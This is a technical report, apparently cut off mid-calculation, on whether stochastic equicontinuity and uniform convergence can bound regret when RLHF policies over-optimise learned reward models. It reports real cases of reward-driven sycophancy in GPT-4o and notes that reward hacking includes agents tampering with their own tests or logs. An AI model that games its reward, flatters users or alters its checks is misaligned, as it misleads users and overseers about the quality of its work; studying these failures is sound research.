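# Stochastic equicontinuity and the over-optimisation of learned reward models

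## What is over-optimisation of a learned reward, and which errors could a bound control?

A reward model is a function that scores a language model's answers. Developers tune it on human judgements so that answers people prefer tend to score higher, then train or steer the language model towards high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) was an important early example. The scores are only an estimate of what people want. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further training or steering raises the scores but makes the answers worse.

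A similar problem arises in statistics when someone chooses the parameter that maximises a sample average and hopes that it is also good for the whole population. Econometricians often justify that hope with stochastic equicontinuity, a condition under which a random function, with high probability in large samples, changes little over small neighbourhoods of its parameter space. RLHF also maximises an estimated objective, so the same condition might limit the damage from over-optimisation.

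Over-optimisation has caused real problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company judged that this had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a rise in goblin metaphors to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally favoured them. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, that signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them.

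### From comparisons to a score

Write x for a prompt, y for a response and r*(x, y) for the true reward: what people actually prefer, as a number that nobody observes. What developers can observe is a comparison. An annotator reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, assumes that the odds of each pick depend only on the difference in reward:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

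If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

Now take n comparisons, and let yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ be the preferred and the rejected response in the i-th. The fitting step looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means maximising the average log-likelihood:

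L_n(r) = (1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

The maximiser is the learned reward r̂. In the simplest version, r is linear, r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of features from inside a pre-trained language model (4,096 for LLaMA 7B) and η is a list of weights. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the fit is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, not just η.

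The learned reward r̂ is an M-estimator, meaning that it maximises or minimises a sample average, and this is why econometric theory can be applied to it. It is still an M-estimator under a common shortcut, in which annotators rank several responses at once and developers split each ranking into pairs (four responses make six pairs) as if every pair were a separate judgement. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, point out that InstructGPT's reward model was trained this way. The result is no longer the true maximum-likelihood estimator, but it still converges, with a larger asymptotic variance.

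Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward, because adding the same constant to every response's reward leaves the differences between rewards, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. Calling a learned reward "too high" therefore requires a convention for where zero is. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted every reward so that its average under the starting model was zero. The rest of this report uses the same convention.

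With unlimited comparisons from the same source, the fitting procedure would return a limit reward r̄. If people choose as Bradley and Terry assumed, and if r* belongs to the family of functions that the developers fit, then r̄ agrees with r* wherever the comparisons determine r*. Otherwise r̄ is only the best available approximation, and which approximation is best depends on which responses the annotators saw.

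### Searching for a policy

A policy π gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y|x). Its true value J(π) is the expected true reward r* of its responses over the population of prompts. Replacing r* with r̂ gives the learned value Ĵ(π), and replacing it with r̄ gives the limit value J̄(π). The search starts from a reference policy π_ref, typically a language model already trained on human-written examples. In the simplest setting, the responses that the annotators compared also came from π_ref.

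Best-of-N sampling is the simplest search. It draws N responses from π_ref, scores each with r̂, and returns the one with the highest score (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*). This defines a new policy without changing any weights. The usual measure of how far the new policy lies from π_ref is the KL divergence K, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new policy's responses, measured in nats. For best-of-N, K equals log N − (N − 1)/N, provided that scores never tie. K grows very slowly with N. Gao and colleagues drew up to 60,000 responses per prompt and reached about 10 nats.

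Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The policy generates responses, r̂ scores them, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes the high scorers more probable, a small step at a time. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting, so that the objective becomes

Ĵ(π) − τ·K(π), with K(π) the KL divergence of π from π_ref.

If the search were over all policies, the maximiser π(y|x) would be proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r̂(x, y)/τ). When τ is large, this policy stays close to π_ref. As τ approaches zero, its probability concentrates on the responses with the highest r̂. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) caps K instead of penalising it, which leads to the same family of policies.

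Best-of-N searches afresh at every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't, because it must settle on one set of weights from the prompts it has, and so it really maximises the sample reward objective

Ĵ_m(π) = (1/m) Σⱼ (expected r̂ of π's response to prompt xⱼ),

over m sampled prompts, less any penalty. Call the policy that comes out π̂.

### Inflated scores and lost value

Two numbers describe what can go wrong. Regret is J(π*) − J(π̂), the true value lost by using π̂ when the best policy in the class was π*. Score inflation is Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂), the amount by which the learned reward overstates the chosen policy. (Usage varies. Zhu and colleagues call regret "sub-optimality", while in online reinforcement learning, as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note, "regret" usually means a shortfall that accumulates over time.)

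An overconfident learned reward is easy to confuse with a mistaken one, so here is an invented example with one of each. It has a single prompt and three possible responses, and the reference policy gives each response with probability one third.

| Response | True reward | Overconfident learned reward | Mistaken learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| B | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| C | −2 | −3 | −3 |

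With the overconfident reward, a search for the highest-scoring response returns A. Its score is 5 and its true reward is 3, so score inflation is 2. Regret is zero because A is the best response, and inflation causes no regret as long as the best response still has the highest score.

The mistaken reward orders two of the three pairs correctly and gets only A and B the wrong way round. A full search returns B, which scores 2 and is worth −1. Score inflation is 3, regret is 4, and the policy has ended up below π_ref, whose value is 0. Best-of-N gets there by an odd route:

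| N | Learned value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.75 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 1.98 | −0.93 |

Going from one draw to two mostly removes C, which is truly the worst response. Further draws mostly replace A with B. Everything past N = 2 is over-optimisation in the strict sense that Aouad and colleagues use, where more learned reward means less true reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a similar two-point example, in which the reward looks predictive in training but optimising it lowers the true acceptance rate. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that the error to worry about is the one at the response the search selects. That error can be large even when the average error over the comparisons is small.

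A policy can also have inflation and regret without over-optimisation. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of learned reward then brings, on average, half a point of true reward. The learned reward overstates the policy's true value by a growing amount, and regret is generally positive because the search selects partly for noise, but the true value never starts to fall. Gao and colleagues did see the true score start to fall in their experiments, so this kind of noise can't be the full explanation.

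Much of the literature calls all of this "reward hacking". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists "reward gaming", "specification gaming" and several other names for the same or related problems. Those terms also cover agents that tamper with their own tests or logs, which is a different problem from maximising a fitted score.

### Three errors

For any policy π, adding and subtracting two terms gives

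Ĵ_m(π) − J(π) = (Ĵ_m(π) − Ĵ(π)) + (Ĵ(π) − J̄(π)) + (J̄(π) − J(π)).

This follows from algebra alone, without any assumptions. It is useful because each bracketed term has a different cause and therefore a different remedy, if it has one.

The prompt-sampling error, Ĵ_m − Ĵ, arises because the search used m prompts rather than the whole population. For a policy fixed in advance, it averages out as m grows, but the search picked π̂ because it did well on those same prompts. In practice, the expected score on each prompt is estimated from a few sampled responses, so this error also includes the noise in those estimates.

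The reward-estimation error, Ĵ − J̄, comes from having a finite number n of comparisons. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) studies a setting where this is the only error in the reward, and the learned reward converges to the true one as the data grow. Over-optimisation still occurs there at finite sample sizes.

J̄ − J is the limit error, and neither more prompts nor more comparisons of the same kind will change it. It may arise because annotators don't choose as Bradley and Terry assumed, or because the family of reward functions is too small. It may also arise because the comparisons cover different answers from those the policy now gives. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard RLHF may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited training data, because the annotators judged the starting model's answers and the policy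 has since moved away from them. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal looks like a limit error too, since ten times as many clicks from users who enjoy agreement would only have measured that preference more precisely.

Score inflation is the sum of reward-estimation error and limit error at the chosen policy. In the earlier example, the mistaken reward overstates response B by 3. If unlimited comparisons would have brought the scores of A, B and C to 2, 0 and −2, then 2 of those 3 points are estimation error and 1 is limit error. A search on the limit reward would have returned A, so the limit error would have been harmless here, though it could cause harm in other cases.

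*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) contains the closest published analysis to this split. It bounds the gap between the sample objective and the true one by a sampling error, a "reward shift" error and a KL clipping error. The clipping error arises because practitioners cut off extreme values when they estimate the KL penalty from samples. The reward shift error covers the whole of Ĵ − J, so it combines estimation error with limit error. These two must be kept separate when studying equicontinuity, because the classical theory of M-estimators is about convergence to a limit, not whether that limit is the right one.

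### Two parameter spaces

Equicontinuity is a property of a random function on a parameter space, and it could apply to two functions in RLHF. One is the average log-likelihood L_n as a function of the reward parameters η. Its randomness comes from the comparisons. The other is the sample reward objective Ĵ_m(π_θ) as a function of the policy parameters θ, the weights of the language model that answers the prompts. The randomness in Ĵ_m comes from the prompts once r̂ is fixed.

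A result about one function doesn't automatically imply anything about the other. Zhu and colleagues' convergence result for the fitted weights concerns the reward side, while *PEGASUS* (2013) concerns the policy side. *PEGASUS* is a policy-search method that uses no reward model and maximises an estimate of value over sampled scenarios. If the estimate is close to the true value uniformly over the policy class, its maximiser is guaranteed to be nearly as good as the best policy in the class.

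Sometimes a single parameter determines both the reward and the policy. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers fit the policy directly to the comparisons, and the quantity τ·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) serves as the reward. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) similarly studies policies of the exponential form above, indexed by the weights of a linear reward. Even then, a small change in the reward can greatly change the policy. With τ = 0.01, increasing a reward difference by 0.05 multiplies the odds between two responses by e⁵, or about 150.

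Let r̂ maximise L_n over the reward parameters, and let π̂ maximise Ĵ_m over the policy parameters, with or without a KL penalty. Suppose that one or both of the random functions L_n and Ĵ_m are stochastically equicontinuous. Does it follow that the regret J(π*) − J(π̂) is below some bound that shrinks to zero as n and m grow, however strongly the policy is optimised? If the bound covers only some of the three errors, which ones does it cover?

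## What does stochastic equicontinuity say, and what does it give an estimator?

The law of large numbers implies that, in a large sample, the sample function is probably close to its limit at any parameter value fixed in advance. This doesn't cover a maximiser, which is chosen because the sample function is highest there, and the sample function may be highest where its error is largest. To trust a maximiser, we need the sample function to be close to its limit at every parameter value at once. Stochastic equicontinuity is the condition we add to the law of large numbers to get this.

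Let Qₙ(θ) be a random function that depends on n observations, Q(θ) the fixed function it estimates, and Θ the set of possible parameter values. In RLHF, Qₙ could be the log-likelihood Lₙ or the sample reward objective Ĵ_m. Pointwise convergence means that, for each fixed θ, the gap |Qₙ(θ) − Q(θ)| goes to zero in probability, meaning that the chance it exceeds any given tolerance tends to zero. Uniform convergence means that the largest gap over all of Θ goes to zero in probability.

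If Θ has only K members, pointwise convergence is enough, because the largest of K gaps is at most their sum. Shi calls this the trivial case in *Some Useful Asymptotic Theory*. The argument fails when Θ has infinitely many members, because the gap may still be large at some θ however large n is.

### The definition

Equicontinuity was originally a property of nonrandom functions. A sequence of functions is equicontinuous if, for each θ and each ε > 0, there is a single distance δ > 0 such that every function in the sequence changes by less than ε within δ of θ. The functions θⁿ on [0, 1] are not equicontinuous. Each is continuous, but near θ = 1 they get steeper without limit as n grows, so no single δ works for all of them.

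Newey (1991), in *Uniform Convergence in Probability and Stochastic Equicontinuity*, extended the idea to random functions. Qₙ is stochastically equicontinuous if, for every ε > 0 and α > 0, there are a random variable Δₙ and a sample size n₀ such that for all n ≥ n₀

P(|Δₙ| > ε) < α,

and every θ in Θ has an open neighbourhood N(θ) with

sup |Qₙ(θ′) − Qₙ(θ)| ≤ Δₙ, where the supremum is over θ′ in N(θ).

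Stochastic equicontinuity means that you can surround each parameter value with a small region, fixed before the data arrive, so that in large samples Qₙ very probably changes little inside any of the regions. The regions can differ in size, but they can't shrink as n grows, and the same Δₙ must bound the change in Qₙ within every region.

Shi gives a version that makes it easier to show that the condition fails. Under stochastic equicontinuity, for any two random sequences of parameter values whose distance from each other goes to zero in probability, the difference between the function's values at those two points must also go to zero in probability.

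Pötscher and Prucha (1994), in *Generic uniform convergence and equicontinuity concepts for random functions*, found that the econometrics literature used the term "stochastic equicontinuity" for several distinct conditions. A weak version requires that, for each θ, Qₙ is unlikely to change much near that θ. The strong version requires that there is unlikely to be any θ near which Qₙ changes much. Under the weak version alone, Qₙ may still change sharply near some θ, and a search over θ can find it.

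In one of their counterexamples, ω is drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and Qₙ(θ) is 1 if θ = ω and 0 otherwise. For any given θ, the chance that ω lies within δ of it is at most 2δ, so the weak version holds. At each fixed θ the function is zero with probability one, so it also converges pointwise to zero. But its maximum is always 1. An auditor who tested a thousand parameter values chosen beforehand would find no error, while a maximiser would always select ω. Uniform convergence therefore needs the strong version, which Newey's definition expresses.

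### Newey's theorem and its proof

Newey's Theorem 2.1 has two background assumptions: Θ is compact (for parameters that are lists of numbers, this means closed and bounded), and the limit Q is equicontinuous. If Q doesn't change with n, that second assumption just means that Q is continuous. The theorem is then an equivalence:

sup |Qₙ(θ) − Q(θ)| → 0 in probability **if and only if** Qₙ converges to Q pointwise in probability and Qₙ is stochastically equicontinuous.

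The proof replaces infinitely many parameter values with finitely many.

1. Let Rₙ = Qₙ − Q be the error. Over a small neighbourhood, Rₙ can't change by more than Qₙ and Q do between them. Q changes little because it is continuous, and Qₙ changes little because it is stochastically equicontinuous. So Rₙ is stochastically equicontinuous as well.
2. Fix ε and α. Give each θ a neighbourhood on which Rₙ changes by at most Δₙ, where P(Δₙ > ε/2) < α for large n.
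3. These neighbourhoods cover Θ. Because Θ is compact, finitely many of them are enough. Call their centres θ₁, …, θ_J. The number J may be enormous, but it doesn't grow with n.
4. Any θ lies in one of those J neighbourhoods, so its error is at most the error at the centre plus the change on the way there: |Rₙ(θ)| ≤ maxⱼ |Rₙ(θⱼ)| + Δₙ.
5. Pointwise convergence makes the error at each centre go to zero, and there are only J centres, so the largest of those errors also goes to zero. For large n it exceeds ε/2 with probability below α. The largest error over all of Θ therefore exceeds ε with probability below 2α.

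Conversely, uniform convergence implies pointwise convergence. It also implies that the error Rₙ is stochastically equicontinuous, with Δₙ = 2 sup |Rₙ|, because the error can't differ between two points by more than that. Since Q is continuous, Qₙ is then stochastically equicontinuous too.

Shi illustrates the need for compactness with the function x/θ for θ in (0, 1], a set that is bounded but not closed. If X has mean μ and sample mean X̄, the sample average of X/θ differs from its expectation by (X̄ − μ)/θ. When X̄ is off by 0.01, the error is 0.01 at θ = 1, 1 at θ = 0.01 and 100 at θ = 0.0001. The error vanishes at every fixed θ as the sample grows, but it has no upper limit across the set. Newey's neighbourhoods still exist, but they shrink towards zero width as θ approaches zero, and no finite number of them covers the set. Shi's own theorem needs only a bounded set because it uses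 a stronger definition of stochastic equicontinuity, in which one radius must work for every θ.

Because the result is an equivalence, any proof of uniform convergence on a compact set with a continuous limit must establish stochastic equicontinuity, even if only implicitly. The theorem also applies when Qₙ is not a sample average and when the data are dependent, provided that pointwise convergence holds.

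### A condition that is easier to check

Checking the definition directly is awkward, so Newey supplies a sufficient condition. Suppose that for all a and b in Θ

|Qₙ(a) − Qₙ(b)| ≤ Bₙ · h(d(a, b)),

where d is the distance between parameter values, h is a function with h(0) = 0 that is continuous at zero, and Bₙ is bounded in probability (for any α, some fixed number M exceeds Bₙ with probability at least 1 − α in large samples). With h(d) = d this is a Lipschitz condition, and Bₙ is a ceiling on the slope of Qₙ.

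To get stochastic equicontinuity, we choose the M that corresponds to α and make the neighbourhoods small enough that h stays below ε/M inside them. Then Qₙ changes by less than ε within every neighbourhood, except with probability α.

The fit of a linear reward model satisfies this condition. That result isn't in Newey's paper, but the derivation takes only a few lines. Let dᵢ be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected response in comparison i, so that comparison i contributes log σ(η·dᵢ) to the log-likelihood. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which always lies between 0 and 1. Changing the weights from a to b therefore changes that contribution by at most ‖dᵢ‖·‖a − b‖, and averaging gives

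|Lₙ(a) − Lₙ(b)| ≤ ((1/n) Σᵢ ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖a − b‖.

Here Bₙ is the average length of the feature differences. If that length has a finite mean, Bₙ converges to it, and Lₙ is stochastically equicontinuous. The condition is easy to satisfy for reward models, at least linear ones.

The inequality must hold with the same Bₙ for all pairs of parameter values. Pötscher and Prucha show that if the constant can vary with θ, the inequality in general implies only the weak version of equicontinuity, which their random spike also satisfies.

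The Lipschitz condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Qₙ may even jump. Newey and McFadden (1994), in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, prove uniform convergence for averages of independent terms that are continuous at each given θ with probability one and that stay below some function of the data with a finite mean. Their example is the maximum score estimator, which in effect picks the weights that predict the most yes-or-no choices correctly. The share of comparisons that a linear reward model ranks correctly has the same form. As the weights change, a comparison flips abruptly from wrong to right, so no slope bound exists. But different comparisons flip at different weights, and in a large sample the jumps blur into a smooth curve. (Shi adds a technical measurability condition to the result, not knowing of a correct proof without it.)

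### From uniform convergence to a good maximiser

Newey and McFadden's basic consistency theorem concerns an estimator θ̂ that maximises Qₙ over Θ. It has four conditions:

- Q has a unique maximum, at θ₀ (the identification condition);
- Θ is compact;
- Q is continuous;
- Qₙ converges to Q uniformly in probability.

Then θ̂ converges in probability to θ₀.

The proof starts with three inequalities. For any ε > 0, each of them holds with probability approaching one:

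Q(θ̂) > Qₙ(θ̂) − ε/3,
Qₙ(θ̂) > Qₙ(θ₀) − ε/3,
Qₙ(θ₀) > Q(θ₀) − ε/3.

The first inequality needs uniform convergence, because θ̂ is random and could be anywhere. The second holds because θ̂ maximises Qₙ. The third needs convergence only at the single point θ₀. Together they give Q(θ̂) > Q(θ₀) − ε, so the chosen parameter θ̂ is almost as good as the best one, θ₀.

It remains to show that θ̂ is also close to θ₀. If we remove any small open neighbourhood of θ₀ from Θ, the remaining set is still compact, so the continuous function Q attains a maximum there. By identification, that maximum is lower than Q(θ₀) by some ε > 0. Since Q(θ̂) is less than ε below Q(θ₀), θ̂ must be in the neighbourhood.

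For example, suppose Q(θ) = −(θ − 0.2)² on [0, 1] and Qₙ is within 0.01 of Q everywhere. Then Qₙ is at least −0.01 at θ = 0.2, so its maximum is also at least −0.01. At the maximiser of Qₙ, Q must therefore be at least −0.02, which means the maximiser is within about 0.14 of 0.2. If Qₙ is within 0.0001 of Q everywhere, this bound falls to about 0.014.

Identification, compactness and continuity are needed only to locate θ̂. Regret depends only on the value of the policy that the search returns, so the three inequalities are enough to bound it, and it doesn't matter which of two equally good policies is returned.

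Reward weights, however, may not be identified. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the likelihood is flat in the weight on any feature that both responses share, such as the length of the prompt. The fitted weight needn't converge, although the reward differences still can. Newey and McFadden show that the probit model, a close relative of the logistic one, is identified when the second-moment matrix of the regressors is nonsingular. For Bradley–Terry comparisons, the corresponding requirement is that no combination of features always cancels between the two responses.

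For maximum likelihood, identification is also all it takes for the limit to peak at the truth, apart from a mild moment condition. Let f(z|θ) be the probability that the model gives to an observation z, and suppose that the data really do come from f(z|θ₀). For any other θ, Jensen's inequality gives

E[log(f(z|θ)/f(z|θ₀))] < log E[f(z|θ)/f(z|θ₀)] = log 1 = 0.

The equality in the middle uses the assumption that θ₀ generated the data. If people don't choose as Bradley and Terry assumed, that step fails, and the limit may peak at a value other than θ₀.

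Newey and McFadden show that if Qₙ is concave and the unique maximum of Q lies inside a convex Θ, pointwise convergence is enough to make the maximiser consistent, even when Θ isn't compact. This works because a concave function can't have an isolated spike, so pointwise convergence implies uniform convergence on compact sets in the interior. The log-likelihood Lₙ is concave in the weights of a linear reward, but it generally isn't concave in the weights of a neural network, and neither is Ĵ_m in the weights of a policy. The lack of concavity also matters in practice, because the theorem is about global maxima, and Newey and McFadden warn that many iterative procedures may stop at a local one.

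### A moving spike

What happens when pointwise convergence holds and equicontinuity doesn't? Keep Q(θ) = −(θ − 0.2)² on [0, 1]. Its maximum is 0, at θ = 0.2. Now let Qₙ be Q plus a triangular spike of height 2 and half-width 1/n, centred at 1 − 2/n:

Qₙ(θ) = −(θ − 0.2)² + 2·max(0, 1 − n·|θ − (1 − 2/n)|).

For n ≥ 3, the spike fits inside the interval, running from 1 − 3/n to 1 − 1/n. As n grows, it gets thinner and moves to the right.

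The spike eventually moves past every fixed θ below 1. It has passed θ = 0.9 once n exceeds 30, and θ = 0.99 once n exceeds 300. It never reaches θ = 1, because its right end is always 1/n short of that point. So at every fixed θ, Qₙ(θ) equals Q(θ) exactly once n is large enough, which is more than pointwise convergence requires.

The maximiser is a very poor estimator. The top of the spike scores at least 1.36, while the highest score elsewhere is 0, so the maximiser is always θ̂ = 1 − 2/n.

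| n | Maximiser | Score Qₙ | True value Q | Regret | Average gap between Qₙ and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.64 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.392 | −0.608 | 0.608 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 1.363 | −0.637 | 0.637 | 0.002 |
| Limit | 1 | 1.36 | −0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |

The score always overstates the true value by 2. Regret increases with n, even though the average gap over the interval shrinks to zero. An evaluation at random parameter values would show steady improvement.

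The failure is easy to see with Shi's version of the definition. The top of the spike, at 1 − 2/n, and its right foot, at 1 − 1/n, are 1/n apart. That distance goes to zero, but Qₙ differs by slightly more than 2 between the two points for every n. The Lipschitz condition fails for the same reason. The sides of the spike have slope 2n, so with h(d) = d the constant Bₙ would have to be at least about 2n, which isn't bounded. No other choice of h helps, because h(1/n) goes to zero and Bₙ·h(1/n) would have to stay above 2, so Bₙ would still be unbounded.

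Newey's condition fails only at θ = 1, where any neighbourhood fixed in advance contains the whole spike once n is large. Removing that point doesn't solve the problem, because although every point of [0, 1) has a suitable neighbourhood, [0, 1) isn't compact, so step 3 of the proof fails. Cutting the interval off at 0.95 does solve it, because the spike lies entirely outside the shorter interval for every n above 60.

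If the spike points downward instead, uniform convergence still fails, with a gap of 2 for every n, but from n = 4 onwards the maximiser is exactly 0.2 and regret is zero. Newey and McFadden mention a weaker, one-sided condition that covers this case. Qₙ must converge to Q at θ₀, and for any ε > 0, with probability approaching one, it must not exceed Q by more than ε elsewhere. Underestimating a bad option therefore does no harm, and the dangerous errors are overestimates of any option and underestimates of the best one.

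Such spikes also occur in ordinary statistics. Newey and McFadden describe a model in which each observation comes from one of two normal distributions with unknown means and variances. If one distribution is centred exactly on a data point and its standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the likelihood of that point goes to infinity, while the other distribution keeps the likelihood of the remaining points above zero. The average log-likelihood therefore has no maximum at any sample size, and parameters that fit one observation but carry little information about the rest can make it arbitrarily large. A lower limit on the standard deviations makes the parameter set compact and restores consistency. But the analyst has to know where to set the limit, and in small samples spurious maxima can still appear at it.

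### The same condition under a magnifying glass

So far the condition has applied to Qₙ itself and has been used to establish consistency. Econometricians also apply it to √n(Qₙ − Q), the error multiplied by √n. For a sample average, the error at a fixed θ is typically of order 1/√n, so multiplying by √n keeps it from shrinking to zero as n grows. Equicontinuity of this scaled error is a much stronger requirement, because the errors at neighbouring parameter values must differ by an amount that is small even compared with 1/√n.

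*Empirical Process Theory for Statistics* (Wellner, 2012) connects this to Donsker classes. A class of functions is Donsker if the magnified errors of their sample averages, taken together as one random function, converge in distribution to a Gaussian process. This happens exactly when the class can be covered by finitely many balls of any given radius and the magnified error is asymptotically equicontinuous, where the distance between two functions is the standard deviation of their difference. One way to verify equicontinuity is to count the balls of radius ε needed to cover the class and check that the logarithm of this number grows more slowly than 1/ε² as ε shrinks. This test becomes harder to pass as parameter spaces get larger. The second half of *Empirical Process Methods in Econometrics*, Andrews's introduction to the field, covers ways of verifying the property.

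What the magnified version buys is a rate of convergence. Suppose that Q falls by at least a multiple of δ² when θ moves a distance δ away from θ₀. Let φ(δ) be the typical size of the largest change in the magnified error within distance δ of θ₀. Noise can then lift Qₙ by about φ(δ)/√n, and it can pull the maximiser out only to the distance where this lift equals the drop:

φ(δ)/√n = δ².

For smooth problems φ(δ) is proportional to δ, and solving for δ gives 1/√n. Wellner also works through a rougher problem, finding the interval of a given length that contains the largest share of the sample. Moving the interval by δ affects only observations near its ends. Their probability is proportional to δ, so the standard deviation of the change is proportional to √δ. With φ(δ) = √δ, the equation gives δ = n^(−1/3). With a million observations, ignoring constants, the smooth estimator is off by about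 0.001 and the interval by about 0.01.

The two uses separate if the moving spike is at 0.2 + n^(−1/8), with height 2n^(−1/4) and the same half-width of 1/n. The largest gap between Qₙ and Q now goes to zero, so Qₙ is stochastically equicontinuous and the maximiser is consistent. But Qₙ is n^(−1/4) at the top of the spike and 0 at θ = 0.2, so the maximiser stays on the spike. At n = 100 million it is at 0.3, which is 0.1 away from the optimum, whereas a 1/√n rate would suggest a distance of around 0.0001. The maximiser is this far away because the spike in the magnified error, √n(Qₙ − Q), is 200 high at that sample size and keeps growing with n.

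The magnified version also helps with two-stage estimators. *Asymptotics for Semiparametric Econometric Models via Stochastic Equicontinuity* (Andrews, 1994) uses it to prove √n-consistency and asymptotic normality for estimators whose objective may contain a function estimated beforehand. RLHF is similar in that the policy's objective contains an estimated function, the learned reward r̂. This similarity is a reason to try the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory's assumptions hold for language models.

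### No sample size, and no choice of target

Both versions of the condition describe a limit, and neither gives a bound for a finite sample. Suppose the original spike keeps its height of 2 until n reaches one billion and then disappears. From that point on Qₙ equals Q, so every assumption of Newey's theorem and of the consistency theorem holds, but a developer with a million observations still has a regret of almost 0.64. The n₀ in the definition can be arbitrarily large. A usable bound needs explicit constants, such as a known upper bound on Bₙ and the number of neighbourhoods in the cover.

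Stochastic equicontinuity also does not ensure that the limit Q peaks at the truth. Suppose that the true value of each θ is −(θ − 0.2)², but Qₙ converges to −(θ − 1)², smoothly, uniformly and as fast as you like. The maximiser goes to 1 and regret goes to 0.64, as in the moving-spike example, even though equicontinuity now holds perfectly. Newey and McFadden class uniform convergence as a "regularity" condition and the requirement that Q peak at the truth as a "substantive" one. Justifying the substantive condition requires knowledge of how the data arose.

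In RLHF, the sample reward objective Ĵ_m converges to the learned value Ĵ, not to the true value J, so equicontinuity in the policy's weights can control only the prompt-sampling error. Equicontinuity of Lₙ helps show that the learned reward converges to the limit reward r̄, but any conclusion about the policy that a search will pick needs a further argument. The limit error J̄ − J does not appear in Ĵ_m or Lₙ.

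## When does uniform convergence bound the loss from optimising a learned reward?

Suppose the learned value Ĵ is close to the true value J at every policy that a search can reach. Then the policy with the highest learned value can't be much worse than the best one. Let Π be the class of reachable policies, π* the one with the highest true value, and u the largest gap |Ĵ(π) − J(π)| anywhere in Π. Adding and subtracting learned values splits regret into three differences:

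J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The outer two are at most u each. The middle one is at most zero, because π̂ has the highest learned value in Π. So

regret ≤ 2u = 2 · sup over Π of |Ĵ − J|.

Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017) use this inequality in *Who should be treated* to analyse rules for assigning people to a treatment. Yin, Bai and Wang (2020) use it in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* for offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy from recorded data without trying it out.

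Regret reaches 2u only if Ĵ underestimates π* by the full u and overestimates π̂ by the full u. An error that is the same for every policy adds no regret, because it cancels when we compare two policies.

### Any search, within a class fixed in advance

The proof assumes nothing about the search except that it ended at the highest score, so the search could be PPO, best-of-N or an attacker with full access to the reward model's weights. Yin and colleagues similarly note that uniform convergence covers any learner, including PPO and heuristics that reward curiosity or diversity.

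If the search stops early, or someone deliberately picks a bad policy, the middle difference may be positive, and for any π in Π

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 2u + (highest Ĵ in Π − Ĵ(π)).

With u = 0.05, every policy that scores within 0.01 of the maximum has regret of at most 0.11. An attacker can still choose a much worse policy, but its low score will make it detectable.

The same argument bounds the loss from over-optimisation. If the learned value is at least as high late in training as it was at an earlier checkpoint, the true value can be at most 2u lower than it was at that checkpoint.

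The same holds for the sample reward objective Ĵ_m if u is the largest gap between Ĵ_m and J. This u is at most the sum of the largest prompt-sampling, reward-estimation and limit errors over Π, so u may be large even if one of these errors is small.

The class has to be fixed before the data arrive. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy answers the m sampled prompts perfectly and every other prompt terribly. Its sample score is 1 and its population value is close to 0. A developer who wrote down a thousand policies before drawing the prompts is very unlikely to have included this one. If the developer can construct policies after seeing the prompts, Π has to include such a policy for every possible sample, and u is then close to 1 however many prompts there are.

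Fixing the class in advance is sufficient but not necessary. Yin and colleagues prove a uniform bound for policies whose estimated value is close to that of the estimated best policy, a class that depends on the data. The amount of data this bound requires doesn't grow with the number of states, whereas their bound for all deterministic policies requires data in proportion to that number.

### A thousand policies

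How large is u in practice? Take a class of 1,000 policies and suppose that, for each policy, Ĵ(π) is the average of n = 10,000 independent ratings between 0 and 1 whose expected value is J(π). Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an average misses its expected value by more than t:

P(|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| > t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

The chance that at least one of the 1,000 averages misses by more than t is at most the sum of the individual chances, or 2,000·exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives

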